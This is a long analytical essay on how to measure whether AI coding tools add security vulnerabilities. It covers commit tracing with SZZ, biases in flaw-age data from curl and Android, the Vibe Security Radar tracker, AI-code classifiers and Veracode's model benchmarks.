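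Many security fixes only add lines. If a programmer forgot to check a password, the repair is to add the check, so there is no old line to trace. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) cites earlier work showing that SZZ often fails when the fix and the original mistake don't overlap, and sometimes they aren't even in the same file. Newer methods use the surrounding code. In one example from *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026), the D-SZZ method found the right commit by tracing an existing statement that used the relevant variables.

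Two commits can also combine to create a vulnerability. For example, one programmer might write a careless function in 2015 that only staff can reach, and another might connect it to the public website in 2022. The software would become vulnerable in 2022, but a method that traces the repaired line would report 2015.

It's hard to say how often the tracing is right, because there is no fully reliable record of which commit introduced each bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) notes that most tests relied on small samples checked by hand, and that the researchers checking them had not written the software and didn't always know enough to identify the right commit. The paper instead built a test set from developers' own records of where bugs came from.

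The 2026 paper on D-SZZ compared the method with six older ones on three hand-checked datasets and one from Linux. It measured recall, the share of fixes for which a method finds the true introducing commit. D-SZZ's recall on the four datasets was 13.6%, 8.9%, 10.4% and 6.6% higher than that of V-SZZ, the best older method. Recall can't exceed 100%, so V-SZZ must have missed at least 12% of the introducing commits in the first dataset, and more if D-SZZ missed any. Studies that used older methods probably misdated a substantial share of their flaws.

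*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) used SZZ to estimate a minimum and a maximum lifetime for each of 549 flaws in Android. The minimum averaged 883 days and the maximum 1,350. Both averages show that flaws last a long time, but the gap of more than a year between them is too large to show whether flaws entered the code before or after a team started using an AI assistant.

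Some studies date flaws using the list of affected versions instead of the commits. This tends to make flaws look older than they are, because advisories often list every version before the fix as affected, even though nobody has checked the early ones. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that flaws typically went undetected for about four years, but warned that this figure was probably too high for the same reason.

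### How long flaws last

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied whether the operating system OpenBSD was becoming more secure with age. They followed it through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and separated "foundational" code, which was there at the start and had not changed since, from everything added later. Foundational code made up 61% of the final version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been there from the start. Reports of these original vulnerabilities became less frequent during the study, so the old code seemed to be losing vulnerabilities.

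This design is useful because it follows a fixed body of code, to which nobody can add new flaws. But fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. The same method would make old code look worse in 2026 because AI tools are now searching it.

Ozment and Schechter also calculated the density of reported flaws in the code added or changed in each version. The density ranged from zero to 0.033 per thousand lines. They warned that these figures would rise as people reported more flaws.

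*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, 1998 to 2020, and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but this may be mainly because developers removed old flaws. Today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

Google has made the strongest claim about decay. It concerns memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as C++ allow these flaws, and newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them. According to the security company ThreatDown, Android had 223 such flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, even though programmers kept adding code in the unsafe languages. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that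 these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

Google (2024) explains the fall by saying that vulnerabilities have a half-life. If the average lifetime is *L* years, the share of flaws still present after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*L*), and half are gone after about 0.69 × *L* years. Old unsafe code therefore becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, and Google can get most of the benefit of Rust by using it only for new code. Google says a large study by Alexopoulos and colleagues (USENIX Security 2022) confirmed this by finding that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code.

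The claim that most flaws are in new code may well be true of Android and false of curl, the file-transfer tool, where flaws last longer. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which the median security flaw in a typical project lasted 438 days. In curl, the median was 2,583 days at the end of 2024. By the formula, if flaws last 883 to 1,350 days on average, as in the Android study, between 56% and 71% of them are less than three years old when someone fixes them. If they last eight years on average, as in curl, only 31% are.

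A vulnerability's lifetime also depends on who is searching for it. The 2023 fuzzing paper used Li and Paxson's 438 days as a benchmark because a shorter median lifetime for flaws found by Google's fuzzing service would suggest that fuzzers were probably finding them sooner than people otherwise would. A short lifetime can therefore be a sign of good searching, while a long one may mean that nobody looked or that someone has just started looking with a better tool.

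### The case of curl

curl is the best-dated project available. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) that he digs through the history by hand for every confirmed flaw until he finds the commit that introduced it. The project publishes the result in machine-readable form. One entry from October 2026, for example, covers a flaw that let a server overwrite a file on the user's computer despite an option meant to prevent this. The entry names the commit that introduced the flaw, the commit that fixed it and every affected version back to 7.20.0, released in 2010.

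Even these dates can be revised. Stenberg announced in his post that a password leak, CVE-2024-11053, was the oldest flaw in curl's history at 9,039 days, or nearly 25 years. curl now lists version 7.76.0, released in March 2021, as the first affected release, so the flaw was less than four years old when he announced it. In March 2026, Stenberg announced a new record, a flaw that had been in the code for 24.97 years.

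By 16 November 2026, curl had published 239 vulnerabilities in total, including 78 between February 2025 and October 2026. Grouping those 78 by the date of the first affected release gives the following result:

| First affected release | Flaws |
|---|---|
| 2013 or earlier | 20 |
| 2014–2023 | 27 |
| 2024 | 12 |
| 2025 | 11 |
| 2026 | 8 |

The dates for the newest 33 come from comparing the numbers of known flaws in successive releases, since a flaw that appears in one release but not the one before must be new in that release. It usually matters little whether a commit reaches users some weeks before or after the turn of a year, but a few flaws in the 2026 row probably entered the code in late 2025.

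Six in ten of the flaws are from before 2024, and a quarter are at least eleven years old. The rise in curl's reports therefore comes largely from the discovery of old flaws. The 18 flaws that curl fixed in June 2026 included both old and new ones. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that the security company AISLE found six of them. The oldest of the 18 dated from 2001, and two first appeared in a release in January 2026.

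The average age of curl's reported vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the trend. It was a little over 2,700 days (about 7.4 years) in 2021, according to *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (2021), and about eight years by 2025. Part of this increase is inevitable, because curl's oldest code gets a year older every year. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the median age had recently dropped from about seven years to six, though Stenberg thought it too early to say whether this would last.

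No comparable breakdown of the flaws reported in 2025–2026 seems to exist for Linux or Firefox. The Firefox data in Shi and colleagues' study end in 2020. For Linux, *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) analyses how long kernel vulnerabilities last, not how many of the latest flaws were introduced in each year. Researchers could probably produce the breakdown, since the D-SZZ paper uses a Linux dataset that links fixes to the commits that introduced the bugs. For now, curl is a single, unusually well-documented example and may not be typical.

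### Why recent years look too clean

Stenberg plots the number of known flaws in each curl release. According to *A curl mountain movie* (2026), version 7.34.0, from 2013, had the most in June 2026, at 101. By mid-November its count had risen to 106. Newer releases have far fewer known flaws, and the newest, 8.23.0, has none.

Curl may still have flaws that nobody has found. Version 8.20.0 came out on 29 April 2026. A copy of curl's page for that version lists the 18 flaws published in June. By mid-November, 46 flaws were known in that version and 33 in the next, 8.21.0. The software in those releases hadn't changed, but people had had more time to find its flaws.

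The same happens when researchers group flaws by the year they entered the code. Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws to the world's software every year, and people find 20% of the undiscovered ones each year. By the end of 2025, people have found 738 of the flaws added in 2020, after six years of searching, and 200 of those added in 2025, after one year. A chart of known flaws by year of introduction falls by nearly three quarters between 2020 and 2025, even though programmers added the same number each year.

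The bias may be even stronger just after a release. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the period between a release and its first reported flaws, which it called a honeymoon. If people need time to learn new code before they can find its flaws, the chance of discovery in the first year is lower than 20%, and the newest code appears to have even fewer flaws.

A raw comparison of known flaws in code written before and after, say, 2023 is strongly biased in favour of AI. Unless a study corrects for this bias, finding fewer known flaws in recent code is very weak evidence that AI hasn't made code worse.

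### Correcting for the missing flaws

The usual tool is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. The researchers don't know how long those patients will live, but they know that each has survived at least, say, four years, and the method uses this partial information.

Survival analysis works well for flaws that defenders already know about. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it to study how long open-source projects take to write a patch, and finds a median of 34 days. It treats flaws without a patch the way a medical study treats patients who are still alive. The 34 days measure repair, while the seven years that a typical curl flaw stays in the code mostly measure discovery, although people call both the lifetime of a vulnerability.

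Latent flaws are harder, because nobody has a list of them. It's as if the medical researchers only heard about patients after they had died and had to estimate how many were still alive. Statisticians call such data truncated. Analysts can estimate the total from the pattern of past discoveries. In the example, people find 200 of the flaws introduced in 2020 in the first year, 160 in the second and 128 in the third. Each number is 20% lower than the last, which implies that a flaw has a 20% chance of being found each year. An analyst can then divide the number found by the share that people should have found by now. This gives 738 ÷ 0.738 = 1,000 for 2020 and 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 for 2025, which removes the false improvement.

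This works only if the chance of discovery stays the same. Suppose that AI tools raise it from 20% to 50% in 2026 for flaws of every age, and that programmers still add 1,000 flaws a year. An analyst who keeps assuming 20% gets these results at the end of 2026:

| Year the flaws were added | True number | Found by end of 2026 | Estimate assuming 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,000 | 869 | 1,100 |
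| 2023 | 1,000 | 744 | 1,260 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,667 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

The number of flaws added per year hasn't changed since 2020, but the simple correction makes it seem to have more than doubled, and to have risen fastest just when AI was writing more of the code. The raw counts have the opposite problem and make recent code look too good. Someone who wanted to show that AI coding was a disaster, or that it was harmless, could choose the method that gave that result.

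A better correction uses old code as a gauge, because nothing programmers did in 2026 could have changed the number of flaws introduced in 2020. At the old rate of discovery, people would have found 52 of those flaws in 2026. They found 131, two and a half times as many, so the chance of discovery must have risen from 20% to 50%. Dividing the 500 flaws found in code from 2026 by 0.5 gives 1,000 again.

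This can be tried roughly on curl by comparing the flaws published from February 2025 to October 2026 with those published in the same 21 months four years earlier, which curl's records also make possible:

| | Published Feb 2021–Oct 2022 | Published Feb 2025–Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old flaws | 10 (from 2009 or earlier) | 20 (from 2013 or earlier) |
| Middle-aged flaws | 11 (from 2010–2019) | 27 (from 2014–2023) |
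| Recent flaws | 11 (from 2020–2022) | 31 (from 2024–2026) |
| Total | 32 | 78 |

Recent flaws made up 34% of the total in the earlier period and 40% in the later one. The mix of ages hardly changed while the total more than doubled, so most of the increase must come from better or more intensive searching. Recent flaws increased by a factor of 2.8 and old ones by a factor of 2. That could mean that curl's new code has become worse, but the numbers are too small to tell. The ratio between the two growth factors is 1.4, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 4, so the data are consistent with either a doubling or a fall in the rate at which new flaws enter the code.

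Larger projects would give a narrower range, but we would still have to assume that new tools help equally with old and new flaws. If AI tools are especially good at finding a kind of mistake that was more common in the 2000s, the old flaws will overstate how much the chance of discovery has risen, and the new code will look too clean. If companies use the tools mainly on recent changes, the error goes the other way. More data of the same kind can't fully settle this. A flaw's age is the year it was discovered minus the year it was introduced, so a change in the code, a change in the search and an effect of age can produce the same pattern.

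### Running one detector over old and new code

A research team could scan old and new code in the same way instead of relying on the flaws people happened to find. It would choose a few hundred projects and retrieve each one as it stood on 1 January of every year from 2018 to 2026. It would then run one version of one detector, with the same settings, on every copy, and check a random sample of the findings by hand to estimate how many were real. Finally, it would compare the estimated number of real flaws per thousand lines across the years. The 2026 code would get the same scrutiny as the 2018 code, so the team wouldn't have to wait years for people to find the flaws in the newer code.

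The team should measure vulnerability density in the code added each year as well as in the whole program. The density in the whole program shows whether the number of vulnerabilities per line is rising, but most of that code is old, so a change in the quality of new code could take years to show up. The density in the added code is a better guide to how many vulnerabilities are entering the program, although that number also depends on how much code is added.

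None of the lifetime studies discussed above used this design, and it isn't clear that anyone has since 2025. A different, common approach is to run a new tool on today's code and date the flaws it finds. For example, Joshua Rogers, a researcher at AISLE, reported several of the flaws that curl published in October 2026, and curl's records trace them to releases from 2005, 2010, 2017, 2018 and 2024. Those dates are useful, but this approach misses flaws from 2005 that people have already fixed, which the snapshots would still contain.

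A fixed detector finds only certain kinds of flaws. If programmers stop making the mistakes it can detect and start making others, it will show an improvement that isn't real. This matters for AI-written code, which may contain different mistakes from code written by people. A scanner with rules from 2018 may also fail to analyse code that uses a web framework from 2025.

Using an AI model to find flaws creates a further problem, because its training data can include public advisories, fixes and blog posts about famous old vulnerabilities. When it examines a 2018 copy of a program, it may report a flaw described in that data that it would never have found from the code alone. It has no such help with the latest copy, because nobody has written about that copy's flaws yet.

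The effect could be large. Suppose the code added in 2020 and the code added in 2026 each contain 1,000 flaws, but 738 of the 2020 flaws are public and none of the 2026 flaws are. A model that finds 90% of public flaws and 30% of the others will find 743 flaws in the 2020 code and 300 in the 2026 code. The 2026 code will then appear to have 60% fewer flaws, even though both have the same number.

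Leaving out all flaws that were public when the model was trained reverses the bias. The model then finds only 79 flaws in the 2020 code but still 300 in the 2026 code, so the new code looks nearly four times as bad. Most of the 2020 flaws are excluded just because people had time to find them. A careful study could report the counts both with and without the public flaws. The result would be fairly convincing if both counts showed the same trend, and otherwise readers would at least know how much it depended on flaws the model had memorized.

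The team could also use a fuzzer, which doesn't draw on old advisories. But a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, so it would miss something like the password leaks in curl, and someone would have to write code to connect it to each old version of each program. The starting inputs also often include files that triggered past crashes, which would again make old flaws easier to find than new ones, so the team would have to remove those files first.

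## How many vulnerabilities can be traced to AI-written code?

After tracing a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, researchers can check whether an AI tool helped write that commit. Many coding tools leave a signature, such as a line in the commit message naming the tool as co-author. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech's SSLab research group, uses these signatures to count vulnerabilities in AI-written code. Its name refers to "vibe coding", which means letting an AI tool write software and barely reading the result. The count starts in May 2025.

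### How the Radar finds its cases

Vibe Security Radar publishes its method, which comes down to five steps:

1. The software collects security advisories from public databases, including the NVD, GitHub's own database and OSV, which covers open-source software. Some advisories have a CVE number and others only GitHub's identifier.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. Many advisories link to the fix. For the rest, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the flaw's number.
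3. It traces the repaired lines back to the introducing commit with a version of SZZ.
4. It checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, which may be a co-author line, a bot's email address or a stock phrase in the message. It ignores routine bots, such as those that update a project's third-party components.
5. A language model examines the flaw and the signed commit, and judges whether the commit really caused the flaw.

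The last step is necessary because the AI-signed commit may have touched the same file without causing the vulnerability. According to Georgia Tech SSLab, a first model screens out clearly unrelated AI commits, and about 80% of the cases it passes are real. A second model then investigates by reading the files and the project's history. An earlier version of Vibe Security Radar had three models vote on each case instead.

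One flaw that passed these checks, in a program called MyTube, let an attacker who wasn't logged in become an administrator by registering a passkey. The Radar attributes the faulty code to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The count and its proportions

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the team traced six of the flaws published in January 2026 to AI-written code, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 cases from 2025, which brings the total to 74. The Radar's page later showed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories, 24% of which had a fix to trace.

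The Radar's count of 78 cases, which ends on 24 March 2026, seems to be its latest. *Vibe Coding*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama written after mid-July, still gives the same figure and end date. The Radar therefore doesn't cover the months in which the number of CVE entries rose fastest.

The CVE catalogue gained about 5,900 entries in March, so 35 cases are about 0.6% of the month's total. This is probably a little low, because The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the count of 74 to 20 March. At the month's average rate, the catalogue had gained about 3,800 entries by then, making the share 0.9%. The share also depends on how many flaws the Radar could examine. If 24% of those 3,800 entries had a fix to trace, the 35 cases were about 4% of the entries with a fix. Over the whole period, the 78 cases are 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories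 with a fix.

Part of the jump from six cases to 35 in two months may reflect how many people were looking for flaws in one project, OpenClaw, that winter. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, and its developers rely heavily on AI coding. It accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and for five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page.

### Why the count is a lower bound

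The Radar can find a case only if the software is open source, someone has published the flaw, a fix is available, and the commit that introduced the flaw still has an AI tool's signature. Many developers remove the signatures. Some tools never add one, such as the version of GitHub Copilot that suggests the next few lines while a programmer types.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number of cases in open-source software was probably five to ten times higher than the Radar's count, roughly 400 to 700. He based this on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm a link to AI in only about 20 of them because the developers had removed most traces of AI tools.

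If AI wrote the faulty code in all 300 cases, the Radar found one in 15. Zhao's factor of five to ten is lower, presumably because he expects other projects to remove fewer signatures, but he gives no calculation. OpenClaw is also a poor project to generalise from, because Zhao picked it for its developers' heavy use of AI and their habit of removing the traces.

The missing fixes alone might justify multiplying the Radar's count of 78 by about four. If AI introduced the same share of flaws in the 76% of advisories without a traceable fix, the total would be about 325. But many of those advisories probably concern closed-source products, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that code AI wrote. The true number is almost certainly above 78, but the estimate of 400 to 700 is an educated guess.

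### Why Claude Code leads

The Register attributes 27 of March's 35 cases to Claude Code, four to Copilot, two to Devin and one each to Aether and Cursor. Zhao warned that Claude Code has the most cases partly because it "always leaves a signature".

Searching for the traces that AI tools leave can miss much of a tool's work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names and the configuration files that some tools need. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code and only 843 by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Yet a different dataset has 814,522 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting) by Codex and only 5,137 by Claude Code. When maintainers accept a pull request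 from Codex, they often squash its commits into a single new one, which erases the agent's name.

A tracker that reads commits will attribute many flaws to Claude Code and almost none to Codex, even if both write equally flawed code. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, is nearly as hard to detect. Khosravani and Mockus found its configuration file in 28,909 projects but couldn't attribute any commits to Cursor.

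"Always" is also too strong for Claude Code. Of the 21,078 projects with one of its configuration files, 36% had no commit with its signature. Some of these projects' developers may never have used the tool, but others probably used it and committed the code without the signature.

### Labels and classifiers

Researchers can identify AI-written code by a declared label, such as a signature in a commit or a comment crediting ChatGPT, or with a statistical classifier, which estimates from the code itself whether AI wrote it. Georgia Tech wants to add a classifier to the Radar, since models may name variables, structure functions and handle errors in recognisable ways.

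Labels are usually right when present. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Every bot account in their samples belonged to an AI tool. Signatures in commit messages were right 75% of the time in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data, after they corrected one of the search patterns. Some mistakes were hard to avoid, such as mistaking human programmers named Claude for the AI tool.

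A label can still overstate the AI's role. In about 5% of the correct message signatures, a person had written the commit and listed the AI as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that people and AI tools often take turns on the same code, so a flaw may have no single author.

Classifiers can cover code without labels, but they make many more mistakes. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a classifier to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. They had tested it on about 40,000 files that people wrote between 2008 and 2010 and about 40,000 that 11 AI models wrote for the test. It recognised 72% of the AI files, but the precision they report implies that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI.

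At that error rate, the classifier would label 29% of the files as AI-written in a repository where nobody had used AI. Wang and colleagues report AI shares from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript. The usual correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported share and divides by the difference between 72% and 29%. The corrected share is about 38% for TypeScript and less than zero for Java.

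A negative share is impossible, so the classifier's error rate on real code must differ from its error rate in the test. One likely reason is that programmers wrote differently in 2024 than in 2009. The reported trend in AI use is also hard to believe. For languages such as C and Java, the reported AI share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and fell to about 19% in early 2023.

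Wang and colleagues conclude that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities, but that in every language AI was responsible for a larger share of those introduced than of those fixed. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. But with so many false alarms, mislabelled human code could account for all of the flaws attributed to AI, so these results are weak evidence of AI's share.

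### How misclassification changes a comparison

Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 files, and that 10% of the AI files have a flaw, compared with 5% of the human files. A classifier with the error rates above would sort them as follows:

| | Really AI | Really human | Total | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI | 144 | 232 | 376 | 6.9% |
| Labelled human | 56 | 568 | 624 | 5.4% |

AI-written files are twice as likely to have a flaw as human-written ones, but in this table they seem only 1.3 times as likely because people wrote most of the files labelled AI. If AI code were safer, the same labelling errors would make that difference look smaller too.

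Classifier errors can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose people wrote all 1,000 files, half of them for websites, and 10% of the website files have a flaw, compared with 5% of the others. If the classifier mislabels 40% of the website files as AI-written but only 20% of the others, 8.3% of the files labelled AI will have a flaw, compared with 7.1% of those labelled human. Something like this may have happened with C# in Wang and colleagues' study, where it had nearly the highest share of files labelled AI and the largest gap between introductions and fixes.

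Missing labels distort a comparison of flaw rates less than a count of flaws. If signatures identify only 20 of the 200 AI files in the first example, the other 180 are counted as human and raise the human group's flaw rate from 5% to 5.9%. The signed files still have a flaw rate of 10%, so the ratio of AI to human flaw rates drops only from 2 to 1.7. A study of signed files would miss nine tenths of the AI flaws but still measure most of the difference in rates, provided that the signed files resemble the unsigned ones.

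### Who labels their code?

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". The final set had 7,703 files in which a comment credited an AI tool, and more than nine in ten of them credited ChatGPT. The study treated everything from the comment onward as AI-written and scanned it with GitHub's tool CodeQL.

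The scan found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of the files. In the rest, it found 4,241 weaknesses, or between four and five per file on average. These are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the researchers used a set of rules that also checks whether code is reliable and easy to maintain.

Schreiber and Tippe compared AI tools and programming languages with one another. Without a scan of similar human-written files, we can't tell from the 87.9% whether AI made the code safer or less safe. The files would have to be similar because weakness rates differ by language. CodeQL found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of the Python files, depending on the tool that wrote them, but in only about 9% of the JavaScript files. Comparing AI-written Python with human-written JavaScript could therefore make AI appear to double the risk, even if the difference came from the language.

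The researchers also expected professionals to credit AI less often than other programmers do. The sample may therefore contain many exercises and hobby projects, and it comes from a time when people mostly pasted code from a chat window. It is weak evidence about commercial products that teams build with agents in 2026.

Several newer studies instead examine pull requests by coding agents, and many use the AIDev dataset. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels that their platforms add, and other data attached to commits. The full dataset has 932,791 pull requests. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular repositories because it includes the changed code and reviewers' comments. Codex made 21,799 of the pull requests in this subset, and Claude Code made only 459.

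*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 written by AI agents. A few weaknesses recurred in them, including injection flaws, inefficient text-matching patterns and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. These findings can help reviewers decide what to check, but they don't show how often AI code in general has these weaknesses, because the sample contains only security-related changes.

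*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fixes in GitHub's advisories, distinguishes weaknesses in AI-written code from vulnerabilities that an agent helped fix. This distinction is necessary because a security-related pull request may be an attempt to fix an old flaw. A researcher who counts every advisory in which an agent appears will wrongly attribute flaws to the agents that fixed them.

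*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the project's number of vulnerabilities. This is limited evidence that the code is safe, because most software changes have nothing to do with security, whoever writes them, and "no net change" includes pull requests that remove one vulnerability and add another. The remaining 1.47% can still matter, since at that rate about 13,700 pull requests in the full AIDev dataset would change the number of vulnerabilities, some upward and some downward.

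Whether a study searches commits or pull requests can affect its result. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where a search of commits finds Claude Code. The two searches can also find different mixes of work. Among Devin's changes with a stated purpose, new features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits. New features probably introduce more flaws than small fixes do, so the same agent could look more dangerous in a study of pull requests than in a study of commits.

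### What share of code does AI write?

Interpreting the Radar's 78 cases requires knowing how much of the code AI tools wrote. Tools that introduced 1% of the flaws in a set of projects would have a higher flaw rate than the other contributors if they wrote 0.5% of the code, but a lower one if they wrote 4%.

Zhao told The Register that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in early 2026. Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits with an AI tool's signature rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. But they counted only projects with at least one such commit, so the share across all projects must be lower. Their archive also lacks many recent commits. It has fewer than two million commits by Claude Code up to April 2026, while Zhao cites more than 15 million.

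AI's share of lines may be higher than its share of commits. In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. The Register also quotes a website's figure of 30.7 billion new lines from Claude Code in 90 days. Even if Claude Code had made all 15 million of its commits in those 90 days, it would have averaged about 2,000 lines per commit. The figure probably includes huge numbers of automatically generated or copied files, so it isn't usable as a denominator.

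Zhao attributes the Radar's low count to AI code that it can't detect. He argues that if AI caused only 74 of 50,000 public vulnerabilities while writing 4% of commits, AI code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he doesn't find credible.

He's right that the count doesn't show AI code to be safer, but undetected AI code is not the main reason. The 4% also comes from signatures, so a developer who removes them lowers both numbers. A bigger problem is that the 50,000 vulnerabilities include flaws the Radar couldn't trace and flaws that people introduced long before these tools existed. Of curl's 78 recently published flaws, only about a quarter first appeared in a release from 2025 or 2026. In projects where flaws last about 14 months, as in Li and Paxson's study, it could be up to half. Here is what happens to the Radar's share when the other flaws are left out:

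| Flaws included | Number | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|
| All advisories | 46,831 | 0.2% |
| Those with a fix to trace | about 11,200 | 0.7% |
| Traceable and introduced since 2025, if half are | about 5,600 | 1.4% |
| Traceable and introduced since 2025, if a quarter are | about 2,800 | 2.8% |

Claude Code appeared in early 2025 and took about a year to reach 4% of commits, so its average share over the period was below 4%. An AI-linked share of 1.4% to 2.8% is roughly what one would expect if AI code had about as many flaws as other code.

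The March data alone would suggest the opposite, that AI code is worse. The 35 cases were about 4% of that month's traceable flaws, or 8% to 15% after the same correction for age, which is well above Claude Code's share of commits. But 35 cases is a small sample, an unknown number of them came from OpenClaw, and the percentages assume that the Radar could trace as many of March's flaws as usual. The denominator is too rough to show which reading is right.

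### Comparing like with like

GitHub's public commits are also the wrong comparison for the Radar, even with the right dates. A full run of the Radar downloads about 10,000 repositories, while GitHub has hundreds of millions, including homework and abandoned experiments in which nobody will report a vulnerability. If AI writes 10% of the code in hobby projects but 2% in widely used ones, an average of 4% overstates AI's share in the widely used projects, which are where researchers look for flaws.

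The kind of code AI writes also matters, because a mistake in a login page is more likely to let an attacker in than a mistake in the documentation. Evidence on which kinds AI writes is weak. Wang and colleagues claim that AI mostly writes tests, documentation and other routine code, and people write most of the core logic. But their classifier labelled 34% of the core-logic files as AI-written, compared with 22% of the tests.

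Khosravani and Mockus compared AI and human commits within the same projects. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an AI tool had made the previous change to the same file. This happened less often than the tools' share of commits would predict. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was one third for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another open-source tool. If AI commits caused more bugs than human ones, one would expect ratios above 1.

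The comparison has a denominator, but it covers all bugs, not just vulnerabilities. It also leaves out bugs that an AI tool fixed, which could be many, because more than half of Claude Code's commits mention fixing a bug. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a case in the program hysteria2 where Copilot introduced a risk that attackers could run their own commands and later helped remove it. The comparison wouldn't count that case against AI. The archive also lacks 15% to 46% of the later commits, so the previous change on record is often not the actual previous change. Khosravani and Mockus call the comparison the weakest of their evidence on code quality.

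The Radar's data would allow a better test. For each traced vulnerability, whether or not AI wrote the code, researchers could compare the commit that introduced it with several others from the same project and month that changed the same kind of file, checking both groups for AI signatures. If 6% of the introducing commits had one and 3% of the others did, AI commits would be about twice as likely to introduce a reported vulnerability. Unsigned AI code would affect both groups, and each flaw would be compared with code from the same period. Researchers would also need to match commits by size, since a change of 500 lines is more likely to contain a flaw than a change of five.

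## Does coding with AI add more vulnerabilities?

Even a well-matched comparison of commits can't show what the same programmers would have written without AI. Someone who lets an agent write a login page might have written a worse one by hand, or might never have written one. Little published evidence compares software released by people or projects that have AI tools with software released by similar ones that don't. Many studies test models with no programmer involved. Experiments with programmers use short exercises that nobody will release. The most careful study of real projects counts scanner warnings, few of which concern security.

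### Tests of models

The security company Veracode, which sells code scanners, runs a widely quoted test of models. Veracode (2025) describes a standard set of 80 programming tasks. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* lists the four kinds of flaw covered in the October 2026 edition:

- SQL injection, the flaw in the web shop's search box.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS), where a page displays one visitor's text in a way that lets it run as a program in another visitor's browser.
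- Weak cryptography, such as an encryption algorithm that attackers can break.
- Log injection, where a program copies an attacker's text straight into its activity log, so that the attacker can forge entries.

A model passes a task if its code avoids the flaw.

| Edition | Average pass rate | Best score in that edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 55% | 72% (GPT-5 Mini, October) |
| July 2026 | 56% | 68% (GPT-5.5) |
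| October 2026 | 62% | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol) |

October's six-point gain in the average is the first real movement, since Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) both describe the average as almost unchanged. The best score has risen by only one point in a year, because GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72%, above the 68% that TechRadar calls the previous record. Most of the gain in the average came from XSS, which Veracode considers the easiest of these flaws to fix by recognising patterns. Models made little progress on problems such as log injection, where they have to follow data through several functions.

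The choice of models also affects the average. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the 56% average pools results from more than 100 models over four rounds of testing, while the October average covers 18 models. In the same release, coding-specialised models average 51% and general-purpose ones 52%. The 56% average can't be higher than both unless the figures come from different sets of models.

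Veracode's prompts contain no security instructions, and it tests the models alone, without the scanners and human reviewers that a company might add. Many people use AI this way, but the pass rate is weak evidence about teams with a careful review process.

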